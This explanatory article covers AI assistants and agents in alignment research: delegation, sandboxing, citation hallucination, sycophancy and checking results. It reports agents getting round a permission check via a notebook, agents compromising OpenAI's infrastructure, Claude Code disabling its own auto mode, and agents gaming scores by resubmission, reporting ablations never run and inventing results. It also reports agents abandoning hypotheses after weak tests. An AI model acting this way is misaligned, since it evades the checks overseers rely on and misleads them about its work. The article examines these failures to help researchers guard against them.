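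The authors rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets they had put together or altered themselves, and dropped the hypotheses when the tests failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was asked for offered no advantage. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail.

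Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the complaints that Kirgis and colleagues made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Goodfire's agents in 2025 had oversold weak results, but the later agents gave up on good questions too early. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that these agents had misrepresented their data in the final papers.

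A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, failed in much the same way. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It did find a real dataset in which the shift had occurred naturally, which the earlier agent had used only for final checks.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own way of answering. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These are good reasons not to treat the scores as precise, but the papers also had clear faults, including running over the nine-page limit. The reviewers found a few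 minor results interesting, including that narrow training on only the style of misaligned answers did not lead to emergent misalignment.

Few researchers hand an agent a whole paper, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers smaller tasks. OpenAI had an agent classify its researchers' coding-agent sessions by whether the task succeeded and how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The figure leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes, and researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect to work. Someone who gives an agent a day's work can therefore expect to step in at some point.

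### Which parts to hand over

In the delegated projects that worked, people chose a score in advance, and each attempt took few enough resources for an agent to make hundreds. Karpathy found that agents also do well when a person has already described the idea in detail. His eight agents had a measurable goal too, so a measurable goal alone is not enough. The score also has to account for easy ways of improving it, such as using more computing time.

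Most alignment questions do not have a score like that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) calls such tasks "fuzzy" and argues that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. A benchmark result is easier to trust than an agent's argument that a model is safe, because a person can look at what the benchmark measures.

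The happiness vector experiment has parts of both kinds. Suppose the researcher asks an agent to find the layer and strength that give the highest happiness rating. She needs to set a minimum rating for whether the text makes sense, which does the same job as the capability check in Chen and colleagues' study. She can also keep back some of the neutral openings and use them only to score the final choice. With both rules in place, she can leave the search running overnight. The search cannot show whether the vector has captured happiness or exclamation marks, so she still has to read the 64 prompts.

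When an agent works on an open question, the best time for a researcher to step in is probably early. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never went back to them. A researcher could let an agent build the experiment but have it ask before dropping a hypothesis and report how large the test was. Answering takes her a few minutes, and she can often tell that a null result from a small synthetic dataset is not a reason to stop.

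### Tools for keeping a person involved

The 2026 agenda for human-guided agentic research makes a similar distinction. It calls work with a defined end point "destination-focused" and exploration "direction-focused". A person can judge destination-focused work by its output, but for direction-focused work they also need to know which paths the agent tried, which it dropped and why. The agenda proposes research on how to show this and how to store results so that someone else can verify them, as well as user studies to find out which interfaces help.

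Its writer had seen the problem first-hand. Claude Code reported finding a way around its own "auto mode", which the writer was studying, but a search of the transcript several turns later showed that it had switched the mode off. The writer also noticed a habit of accepting one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of thinking of a new one, and proposed putting the box for typing one's own instruction at the top of the list of suggestions.

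Safety researchers may need these tools more than other researchers do. The agenda predicts that work on making AI more capable will be easier to automate, because more of it has a defined end point, while safety research depends more on exploration. Demski similarly worried in 2024 about models that speed up engineering but not safety thinking.

The commenter who thought such tools would soon be outdated gave the example of Coordinal Research, a start-up that wanted to build a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would ask the system to replicate a result with some change, and it would run the experiment and return a report. Coordinal raised $125,000 in 2025 and stopped in 2026. Its founder wrote that Claude Code had made an early version of the system redundant, and that a tool he had built for managing parallel agents became more or less a standard feature. In Coordinal's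 last months, he raised the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, from 0.547 to 1.624, which cost about $30,000 in computing. Newer models already match or beat that score.

The case only partly supports the objection. The founder also blames constant fundraising, two splits with co-founders, and trying to do three jobs at once, and a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. It is also unclear whether better models alone will remove the need for guidance. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures with two different models, each running in different software. When they asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve their set-up after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example. Tools that make up for a particular model's weakness will probably not last long, but a readable record of what an agent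 tried should stay useful for longer.

### Permissions, credentials and spending

An agent that can run code can usually do more than its user intended. Coding agents ask for permission before running certain commands, but Goodfire found that they can bypass this check through a notebook. When its agents were refused permission to install software from the command line, they ran the same installation from a notebook cell. A team that gives agents a notebook therefore needs its own security checks, or a sandbox where a bad command can do little harm.

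Seer provides the sandbox and can restrict the agent further. In its tutorial on scoped sandboxes, the agent can call only the functions that the researcher has marked as available, such as one that returns the model's internal representation of a text. This works well when she knows which measurements she needs, but an exploratory project usually needs the full notebook. In the standard set-up, the agent program runs on the researcher's own computer and sends its code to the remote machine. If she has also given the agent command-line access to her computer, the sandbox doesn't restrict the commands it runs there.

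Isolation can fail even in a large company. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that ran its training jobs, then restored it with significant extra restrictions.

Passwords and access tokens need separate care. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents committed an access token to its code repository, where anyone able to read the code could have used it. Researchers can limit the damage by giving each agent its own token that works only for that project, and cancelling it when the run ends. The same precautions apply to the API key used for model calls.

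The agent also should not be able to read the data used to score its work. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to let only a separate scoring program load the held-out tests. Their monitors still flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which file permissions can't prevent. A researcher can limit repeat submissions, or rerun the winning method herself with new random seeds.

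A spending cap limits the loss from a runaway agent but does not make it spend sensibly. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents $3,000 each, and one ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left, while others stopped with most of it unspent. Releasing money in stages is probably better, with some reserved for the larger experiment that follows a promising small one. Chen and colleagues instead gave each attempt 30 minutes on one GPU, so no single bad idea could waste much compute.

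## How do the guides use assistants to search and read the literature?

A coding agent can survey the literature on its own, as Chen and colleagues' agents did before proposing any training methods. Researchers who choose their own questions still need to know what others have tried, but they can't read everything. Nanda gives the most detailed advice on using an assistant for this, and recommends putting very little effort into most papers and a great deal into a few.

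For most papers, the researcher skims the abstract, puts the text in the context window, gets a summary and asks questions about whatever looks relevant. She can then decide whether the paper deserves more time. Nanda wants people to do this alongside their first experiments. He thinks people from academic backgrounds often make the mistake of reading for months before writing any code.

She reads the few papers closest to her project in full, with each paper in the context window of an open chat, and asks about anything that confuses her. Nanda also expects her to write a summary and to be able to explain why the paper exists and what problem it tried to solve. He told Wiblin that people are often too passive and ask the model for a summary, which makes it hard to tell whether they have understood. He often summarises the whole paper to the model in his own words and asks what he missed,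 using an anti-sycophancy prompt to get franker criticism.

A bad summary does the most harm when it makes a useful paper sound irrelevant, because the researcher will probably never open the paper and discover the mistake. She can guard against this by reading the abstract herself, which takes little time.

### Finding the papers

Nanda also uses models to search the literature. He gives the model a review article or one relevant paper to start from, then asks for related work or answers to a particular question. For interpretability, he suggests a long review by many of the field's leading researchers. He warns that they wrote separate sections and often hold strong opinions, so a model that starts from this review may pick up their emphasis.

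Measuring how much a search misses requires a full list of the relevant papers. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) took such a list from a published meteorology review. It has 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. In July and August 2026, they asked five tools, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find articles that use the phrase. The best tool found 42 and the worst 7, and all five together found 57. With access through a university library login, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79.

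Paywalls matter less in alignment, where much of the work appears on open sites, but a site can still block agents from pages that are free to read. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year. Before the login, though, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles on the list because the website blocked its automated requests. Codex found eight. Indexes also differ in how much text they search. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", and Google Scholar returned 183.

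A researcher can ask the tool which sites blocked it and search those herself. She can also set aside a few relevant papers she already knows and check whether the search finds them. Older work needs a separate search, because the five tools that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested together found 78 per cent of the articles published since 2020 but only 48 per cent of those from 1995 to 2019. They ran each tool once on one topic, so their ranking of the products is not very reliable.

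### References that do not exist

Models that cite papers without searching do worst on recent work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up all 69,557 in scholarly databases. Between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent had no confirmed match, depending on the model. The unmatched rate for AI and language processing was 26.6 per cent, the lowest of the four fields. Asking for "recent and influential" references instead of "seminal and foundational" ones raised the rate by 19 percentage points. *GhostCite* (2026), a similar study of 13 models across 40 areas of computer science, found the same pattern, and 98.75 per cent of the references that the models dated to 2025 were false.

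Naser's main figures overstate how much the models invented. More than half of the unmatched references narrowly missed the matching threshold, and most of those were probably real papers with garbled details. With looser matching, the range falls to 9 to 24 per cent. Several of the models were also small and cheap, but larger models can cite badly from memory too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Only about half of the legal rules that the models cited in free-text answers were correct. The rest were the wrong rule or did not exist.

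Searching removes most of this problem. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' five scored searches, every article that the tools named existed, although two of the reports attached wrong titles to real articles. (They excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the published list despite an instruction not to. That search did return one article that does not exist.)

Web links are less reliable. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 53,090 links from ten models and agents, mostly from 2025. Between 5 and 18 per cent did not open. Between 3 and 13 per cent were also missing from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7 per cent of their links,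 compared with 4.8 per cent for ordinary models with search. Google's agent accounts for that gap. It invented 13.3 per cent of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 per cent, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests whether a link opens. The models used it to correct their answers, and the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent in all three. The program could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, and it does not test whether a page supports the claim it is cited for. A researcher can give the same program to her coding agent.

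False references get past reviewers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 sampled submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It also reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, counted more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers published at NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference.

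### The objection to Perplexity

One commenter on Hughes and Perez's post didn't want to use Perplexity, an AI search engine, because of something the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written. He said that Perplexity would take an article's headline and a rough description of it, make up the rest, and present the result as the named author's published work.

*Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test. Between July and December 2025, the team gave the abstracts of 40 medical papers to the free versions of five tools and asked each for ten related references per paper. Perplexity supplied a correct DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, for 55 of its 400 references, compared with 53 for Gemini, 193 for ChatGPT and 253 for Grok. Across all five tools, 47.8 per cent of the references had no correct DOI and did not appear in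 the original paper's reference list. Asking the tools to confirm the DOIs did not seem to help.

At the end of 2025 it was therefore still reasonable to doubt the references given by Perplexity, at least in its free version, and by some of its competitors. Gao and colleagues did not test the commenter's more specific complaint, since a wrong DOI can belong to a correctly described paper. Rao and colleagues mention a very similar case, in which Perplexity attributed invented reviews to named doctors, but they give no date for it and did not include Perplexity in their measurements. Anyone who uses Perplexity should open the cited article before repeating what Perplexity says about it.

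### Checking a summary against the paper

Nanda suggests asking the model to support its answers with quotations, then checking that the quotations are real and make sense. He also puts the same question to several models and merges the answers, or gives one model's answer to another and asks for harsh criticism of every inaccuracy. He says he often skips the checks for invented content because he thinks the best reasoning models are now pretty good.

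Recent evidence partly supports him. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the full text of all 102 articles and had each tool build a table with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A script compared the quotations with the originals. All 100 from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code matched word for word, though Claude Code gave three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101. With the better tools, checking that a quotation is real will rarely reveal a problem.

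Checking that a quotation makes sense in context is more useful than checking only that it is real. The tools also had to judge whether each article discussed the Spanish plume in substance or only in passing. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they misclassified between 40 and 79 per cent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. An alignment researcher could have the same problem with a paper that mentions sycophancy once in its introduction and never studies it. The quotation would be real, but she would have to read the page around it to see how little it supports.

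A table like this is easier to check than a written summary, because a script can test every quotation and the researcher can jump to the page. She needs it for any paper she cites or builds an experiment on, but hardly needs it for papers she is only skimming. Nanda also knows interpretability well enough to notice when a summary sounds wrong, but a newcomer usually doesn't and so has more reason to do the checks that Nanda skips.

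### When two models agree

Nanda recommends that readers who cannot verify an answer themselves ask several models and check that the answers are consistent. If a question matters, he asks all the best models, then has one of them weigh and combine the answers. He told Wiblin that this generally gives moderately better results than asking once. His rule of thumb is that a point is probably not a hallucination if it appears in two models' separate answers.

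The rule depends on how often the models make the same mistakes:

chance that both are wrong = first model's error rate × share of its errors that the second model repeats

Suppose each model is wrong on 10 per cent of points. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 10 per cent of the points the first gets wrong, so both are wrong on 1 per cent of all points. If the second repeats the first one's errors half the time, both are wrong on 5 per cent. The 10 per cent and the half are assumed for illustration.

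Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the repetition on multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate models matched more often. Choosing models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little, since two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often in the first set and seven in the second.

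Those figures leave out the cases where the first model is wrong and the second is right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) includes them. It takes all the questions that at least one of two models got wrong and counts how often both gave the same wrong answer. Across the four pairs of models it shows on a set of hard science questions, that share ranges from 2 to 47 per cent. If the two models in a pair are equally accurate, each repeats 2 to 4 per cent of the other's errors in the pair with the least overlap, and 47 to 63 per cent in the pair with the most. Half is therefore a pessimistic assumption, but some real pairs come close to it.

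Two models seldom invent the same paper, because a made-up paper can have almost any title, whereas a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers. In Naser's test of ten models, 16.5 per cent of the titles named by only one model were real, compared with 87.4 per cent of those named by two and 95.6 per cent of those named by three or more. Nanda's rule works well for deciding whether a paper exists, although looking up the title is quicker.

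Assistants can fail badly when asked what a paper says. Of the 84 articles that mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing, Codex misclassified 66 as substantial and NotebookLM 65, so they made the same mistake on at least 47. Both classified the 18 substantial articles correctly, which means that when they agreed an article was substantial, they were right at most 28 per cent of the time.

Al Kalbani and colleagues also had the three tools write a synthesis of the articles, and again the tools made some of the same mistakes. All three overstated how much researchers agreed, even though the prompt told them not to call anything a consensus without evidence. One described the plume as warm and moist, but it was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles contain the same error, so a second model that read them might well have repeated it.

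Two answers from one model are even less independent. Nanda advises always turning on compare mode in Google's AI Studio, which shows two answers side by side, often from the same model. Ding (2026) analysed an assignment in which graduate students put each question to a model 50 times, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* On hard science questions where GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. Newer models probably do better, since GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, and Nanda was telling readers to avoid models like that in 2025. Compare mode is still useful for showing where a model's answers vary.

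A model can be unreliable at checking another model's answer. *GhostCite* asked its 13 models, with search enabled, to judge 50 valid references and 50 invalid ones. They were right 38 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best reached 56 per cent by rejecting nearly everything, including 88 per cent of the valid references. Criticism of a summary should be easier to check if the critic has the paper in its context window and must quote the passage that contradicts the summary. The researcher can then read that passage and decide which model is right.

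## Can an assistant give honest criticism and help with the writing?

The alignment researchers who answered the 2022 survey wanted good criticism of their work more than any other help. Language models now criticise drafts on request, but they tend to approve of an idea that the user presents as her own. A researcher who types "here is my idea, what do you think?" shows the model which answer she would like. The tendency to agree, called sycophancy, starts in training. Companies train models to give the kind of answers that people rate highly, and raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

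Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much a user's opinion can change a model's answers. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models, first alone and then with a suggested answer from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models gave up a correct answer in 19.5 per cent of cases on average. For science and technology questions, the figure was 47 per cent on the hardest and 11 per cent on the easiest. A new research idea is more like the hard questions, because the model probably has no settled answer of its own.

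### Making criticism the agreeable answer

Nanda recommends what he calls anti-sycophancy prompts, which are worded so that a sycophantic model will criticise the work, usually by pretending that someone else wrote it. One of his examples begins "A friend wrote this explanation and asked for brutally honest feedback" and adds that the friend will be offended if the user holds back. Another starts "I saw someone claiming this, but it seems pretty dumb to me."

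Presenting a draft as someone else's has some experimental support. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models were more sycophantic toward opinions stated in the first person than toward the same opinions in the third person. Seo and colleagues tested 21 wordings. The worst was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28 when X was wrong. Crediting the wrong answer to an expert cut accuracy by 0.16. Models were swayed least when the user admitted to being unsure. Claims of expertise and pleas not to let the user down had little effect.

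These were one-word factual answers, and Seo and colleagues point out that "we" may turn the question into a scenario for the model to continue. Still, a researcher who has spent the day coding with an assistant will easily write "we found that the vector captures happiness", and writing "someone claims" or "I'm not sure whether" instead takes no extra effort.

Nanda's "pretty dumb" wording attributes the work to someone else, but it also gives the model an opinion to agree with, so the sycophancy remains and now pushes the model towards rejection.

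### Invented faults

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of a demand for harshness. It studies memory, the notes an assistant keeps about a user and reads at the start of later conversations. In one experiment, a user describes a setback, such as a failed exam, that uncritical feedback caused, and complains that she got reassurance when she needed correction. The assistant writes a note about this and, in a new conversation, judges an argument that has no flaws.

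Without a note, the five Claude models in the test claimed to find flaws in at most 4 per cent of the sound arguments. With a note, the rate was 64.5 per cent for Sonnet 5, 60.5 for Opus 4.7, 53.9 for Fable 5 and 45.8 for Opus 4.8. All five also marked down fully correct olympiad proofs. About 92 per cent of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, so the models were more or less being told to be strict. Liang and colleagues used only 40 sound arguments, had another model score the feedback, and did not test wordings like Nanda's. But the effect is so large that his prompts probably produce some of it too.

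In the study, Fable 5 missed 18.7 per cent of the flawed arguments when it was not given the note. If a researcher gave it 200 arguments, half of them flawed, it would flag about 81 of the flawed ones and at most 4 of the sound ones, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be right. With the note, it would flag 54 of the sound ones, and even if it also caught every flawed argument, only 65 per cent of its flags would be right. In that best case, every argument it didn't flag would be sound, whereas without the note about one in six unflagged arguments would be flawed. A harsh prompt is therefore most informative when the model finds no flaw, which will not happen often.

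The researcher can judge an objection by whether it gives her something to check. For the happiness vector, she can test the objection "the happy prompts contain more exclamation marks" in a few minutes by removing the punctuation and rebuilding the vector. "The findings may not generalise" is less useful because it applies to nearly every paper about GPT-2. She can also try her favourite prompt for criticism on a published result she already trusts. If the model criticises that result just as harshly, its criticism of her own work is weak evidence of a problem.

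Nanda doesn't expect much from models here. He tells people testing a hypothesis to set a five-minute timer and list the ways it could be false. He then suggests having a model with an anti-sycophancy prompt attack their arguments, which he says "probably won't work, but might be helpful". *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that models often accepted an author's claims without checking them, missed overstated conclusions, and sometimes supported a mistaken criticism with invented references.

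The reviewing agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging, because it anticipated many of the human reviewers' complaints. It had no stake in the project and no history with whoever wrote the paper, and a researcher can get a reviewer like that by opening a new conversation.

### People who think they have made a breakthrough

Sycophancy does more harm over a long conversation, especially to someone with no colleagues to ask. In September 2025, the LessWrong contributor eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* for people who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a chatbot's help. The number of such people had grown in the preceding months.

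The post lists signs that a reader may be in this position. The model confirmed the breakthrough after a discussion of more than eight turns, or had its memory switched on. The reader has never published peer-reviewed work in the field. The theory often combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive" and "emergent". The model may even have told the reader that being sceptical shows that the idea is valid. eggsyntax then proposes three steps:

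1. Give a document describing the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, ideally from a new account and otherwise with memory and personalisation off. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
2. Turn the idea into a hypothesis that makes a quantitative prediction, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, register the prediction publicly, and run the experiment.
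3. Write the shortest clear version, link to the evidence and the model's evaluation, and politely ask people for feedback.

The post supplies a prompt for the first step that does not reveal whose idea the project is. The prompt asks the model to assess the project's validity and novelty, check the mathematics, and keep several hypotheses in mind with a probability for each. It also mentions that some people do real research with models while others have been fooled, and asks which is happening here. The post has no figures on how often a model following the prompt dismisses good work, but given Liang and colleagues' results, asking for careful analysis is probably safer than asking for brutal criticism.

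Evidence also supports starting with a new account. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a model tends to be more sycophantic when it already has context about a user. In Liang and colleagues' study, notes about users who had asked for kindness raised the share of wrong mathematical solutions that Sonnet 4.6 failed to catch from 22.0 to 29.3 per cent. An old request for bluntness can also distort a verdict, so switching memory off helps against undue harshness as well as undue leniency.

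eggsyntax expects that a reader who gets a critical answer will want to show it to the model that helped with the theory, and warns that this model will probably explain the criticism away. The new model may also start to give in once a long discussion shows it what the user wants.

Charlie Steiner objected to the second step. He wrote that plenty of science involves no experiment and some involves no hypothesis, so people might feel the post was using the requirements to shut them out. He would ask whether someone knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that readers who had been fooled would assume any exception covered them. Something like that happened to one reader, who had developed a theory in the style of old cybernetics. The AI had only helped organise the reasoning, so the reader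 half believed the warning did not apply and kept going. The experts this reader wrote to never answered.

A trained alignment researcher is less likely to end up there, but she may well discuss one hypothesis with the same assistant for two weeks. The first step takes her a few minutes.

### Drafting

Most advice on drafting is based on the belief that writing is part of thinking. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda says he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up. He builds a paper around one to three specific claims and writes it in passes, from abstract to bullet-point outline to introduction to full draft, with feedback after each. He gives models small jobs, such as teaching basic statistics and doing a quick literature review to find out what is new. He expects authors to choose the claims and look for holes in them, ideally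 with help from more experienced researchers.

*Writing Advice for Fledging Machine Learning Researchers* is stricter and allows a model only to proofread a finished text. It compares drafting with a model to letting a personal trainer lift the weights. It also recommends writing a first draft before any experiment, as a hypothesis to revise when the results arrive. A student who does this finds out early which part of the argument she cannot yet put into words, which she would not learn if a model wrote that part for her.

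People who already write a lot use models for more tasks. One LessWrong writer's list includes trying different section orders, rewriting a sentence, linking two sections, comparing two versions of a passage, and raising objections. In each case the writer already has an argument and decides what to keep. The list also includes asking for arguments that support a thesis. Another user approved of nearly everything else on the list but objected to this use, because a sycophantic model will supply good-sounding arguments whether or not the thesis is true.

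Models can also help a researcher find unclear passages. Nanda warns that readers understand less than authors expect, and a model in a new conversation, like a reader, has only the text. The researcher can ask it to state the paper's main claims, then compare its answer with what she meant. Sycophancy matters less here because she isn't asking for approval.

Rewriting needs more care because it can change what a paper claims. Nanda distinguishes a claim that something happens in at least one case from a claim that it happens generally, which needs much stronger evidence. If a model changes "steering raised the happiness ratings in GPT-2 Small" to "steering raises happiness ratings in language models", the sentence reads better but makes a claim that nobody tested. The researcher should ask for suggested changes that she can accept one at a time, because edits like this are hard to notice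 in a clean new version.

Blunt feedback may not improve prose much more than gentler feedback does. In a writing study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants revised their drafts after feedback from one of four AI personas. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those with a mildly flattering one. The texts improved in every group, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with no significant difference in final quality. Harsh criticism is useful in research mostly because it might catch a false claim, and a score for writing quality doesn't measure that.

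Nanda uses more AI help on his own blog posts than his advice on papers suggests. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice, then edits the result until he is happy with it. He wrote several widely read posts with substantial help from models, including his guide to becoming an interpretability researcher. He says most of the wording is still his, and that he cuts anything the model adds that would misrepresent him. But he has supervised more than 20 papers, and a student who used this method with a vaguer idea of what she wanted to say would leave much more of the paper to Gemini.

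### LessWrong's rules on model-written text

In March 2025, LessWrong, which published many of these guides, barred first-time writers from including any AI text. Established users could use a model as a writing assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything, left out information they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The site suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words.

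That last condition amounted to a ban on model-written text, and the moderators enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. In 2026, LessWrong replaced the guideline with definitions:

| Counts as model output | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote entirely | Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised | A person's own text containing facts or arguments found with a model's help |
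| Text that a model wrote and a person then edited | Code |

Model output must go into a visibly different block that names the model. The site now automatically rejects any post, from established as well as new users, that its detection software scores above a threshold, and the moderators planned to lower that threshold.

They give a reason that also applies to research papers. Someone who reads a post wants to know what the writer believes, and may ask why she is so confident about a claim. If a model wrote the claim, she may find on rereading that she isn't confident at all. A model's edits can also add qualifiers or swap words in ways that change the meaning without the writer noticing. One moderator was especially concerned about phrases such as "I was surprised by X", which report an experience that the model made up. The equivalent in a paper would be "we inspected the transcripts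 by hand" when nobody had. Agents have already reported ablation studies that they never ran, so a co-author should check such sentences against the log.

Nanda objected that the policy put careful work like his under a label he would read as "skip this". He suggested a range of tags for different amounts of help, or a statement that the author stands by the content as if she had written it herself. A moderator answered that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether that statement is true, and that many long-standing users get it wrong too, though less often than new ones. But the moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine. They did not mind a model transcribing dictation with light editing, or suggesting that a section be moved. The site's detector had given the posts he listed a score of zero.

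In practice, the rule depends a good deal on whether the post reads like a model wrote it. This is convenient for moderators who get many submissions a day, but it is only a rough guide to whether the writer believes what the post says. It will also become harder to apply, since one moderator said in 2025 that recent models had already made AI-generated submissions much harder to recognise. Another moderator thought the policy too relaxed, because publishing a sentence implies that it is interesting enough to deserve the reader's time, and in his view a model cannot vouch for that.

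### Theoretical work

Theorists have fewer ways to check a model's praise. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of alignment closest to Demski's work, look for mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency, goals and rational decisions. Their results are often definitions and arguments, so there may be no experiment to run. eggsyntax concedes in a footnote that the experimental test doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, and advises people in that field to find feedback elsewhere.

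Demski's complaint in 2024 was partly that Claude agreed with whatever he said. Recent models do this much less on mathematics with a definite answer. In Liang and colleagues' tests without memory or any special prompt, Opus 4.7 missed 15.6 per cent of the incorrect solutions that users showed it, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 22.0 per cent. These models can help a theorist check a lemma, but she can't take a lack of objections as proof that it is correct.

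Demski also found that Claude was bad at turning his informal ideas into axioms. He suggested connecting models to proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether the definitions describe what the researcher had in mind. Suppose she defines a corrigible system, one that accepts correction, as one that never acts to stop its operators from switching it off. A system that does nothing meets this definition, so she may learn very little about AI even from a correct theorem about corrigible systems.

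A researcher can test a definition of corrigibility by asking a model for a system that meets the definition but clearly isn't corrigible, or one that is corrigible but doesn't meet it. Asking whether the definition captures corrigibility would get her an opinion on her own idea, whereas she can check each counterexample herself. A harsh prompt does little damage here, because a bad counterexample is usually easy to dismiss. The model only needs to be inventive, and it can still be useful if nine out of ten of its examples fail.

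A researcher can also ask a model how someone from a different school of thought might see their work. A commenter on LessWrong's first policy had asked a model what a "prosaic" alignment researcher, someone who works on systems much like today's, might think of a draft, and reported that the post "is now much better and remains unpublished".

None of these measurements covers the part of theory that Demski cared about most, finding a good formal version of a vague idea. One commenter urged him to publish a concrete task that Claude could not do, since other people would probably find a prompt that worked. Demski agreed that he should try. With a few such tasks, anyone could have repeated his test on each new model.

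## How do model errors get into results, and which checks catch them?

An empirical researcher can check a model's work in ways a theorist often can't, because she has code to run and data to read. Errors can enter through the code, the data, the written report or the interpretation, and a check that works well on one may be useless on another.

### Code that runs and returns wrong numbers

A silent bug lets code run to the end and return plausible but wrong numbers. Nanda gives the example of chat formats. Companies train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins, and different families of open models often use different markers. If an assistant writes a script for one model using another model's markers, the model still answers, perhaps only a little worse. A researcher measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests would get a believable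 percentage and no error message, but the wrong format may account for part of the result.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent looked for the circuit (the set of components that does a particular job) that a model uses to predict several tokens in a row. The agent scored the circuit with a correlation and reported 0.66. A second agent repeated the work from the instructions and got 0.72. The first agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, and its report didn't mention this. The full dataset gave a better score, so the shortcut hadn't inflated the result, but the reported number still didn't measure what the report described.

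Agents also tend to accept strange output if the code doesn't crash. In *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, one agent's electrodynamics scripts ran without error but produced no output. Agents in that test almost never traced such anomalies to their cause. They usually accepted the output, and in the worst cases made up results.

### Answers that the model has already seen

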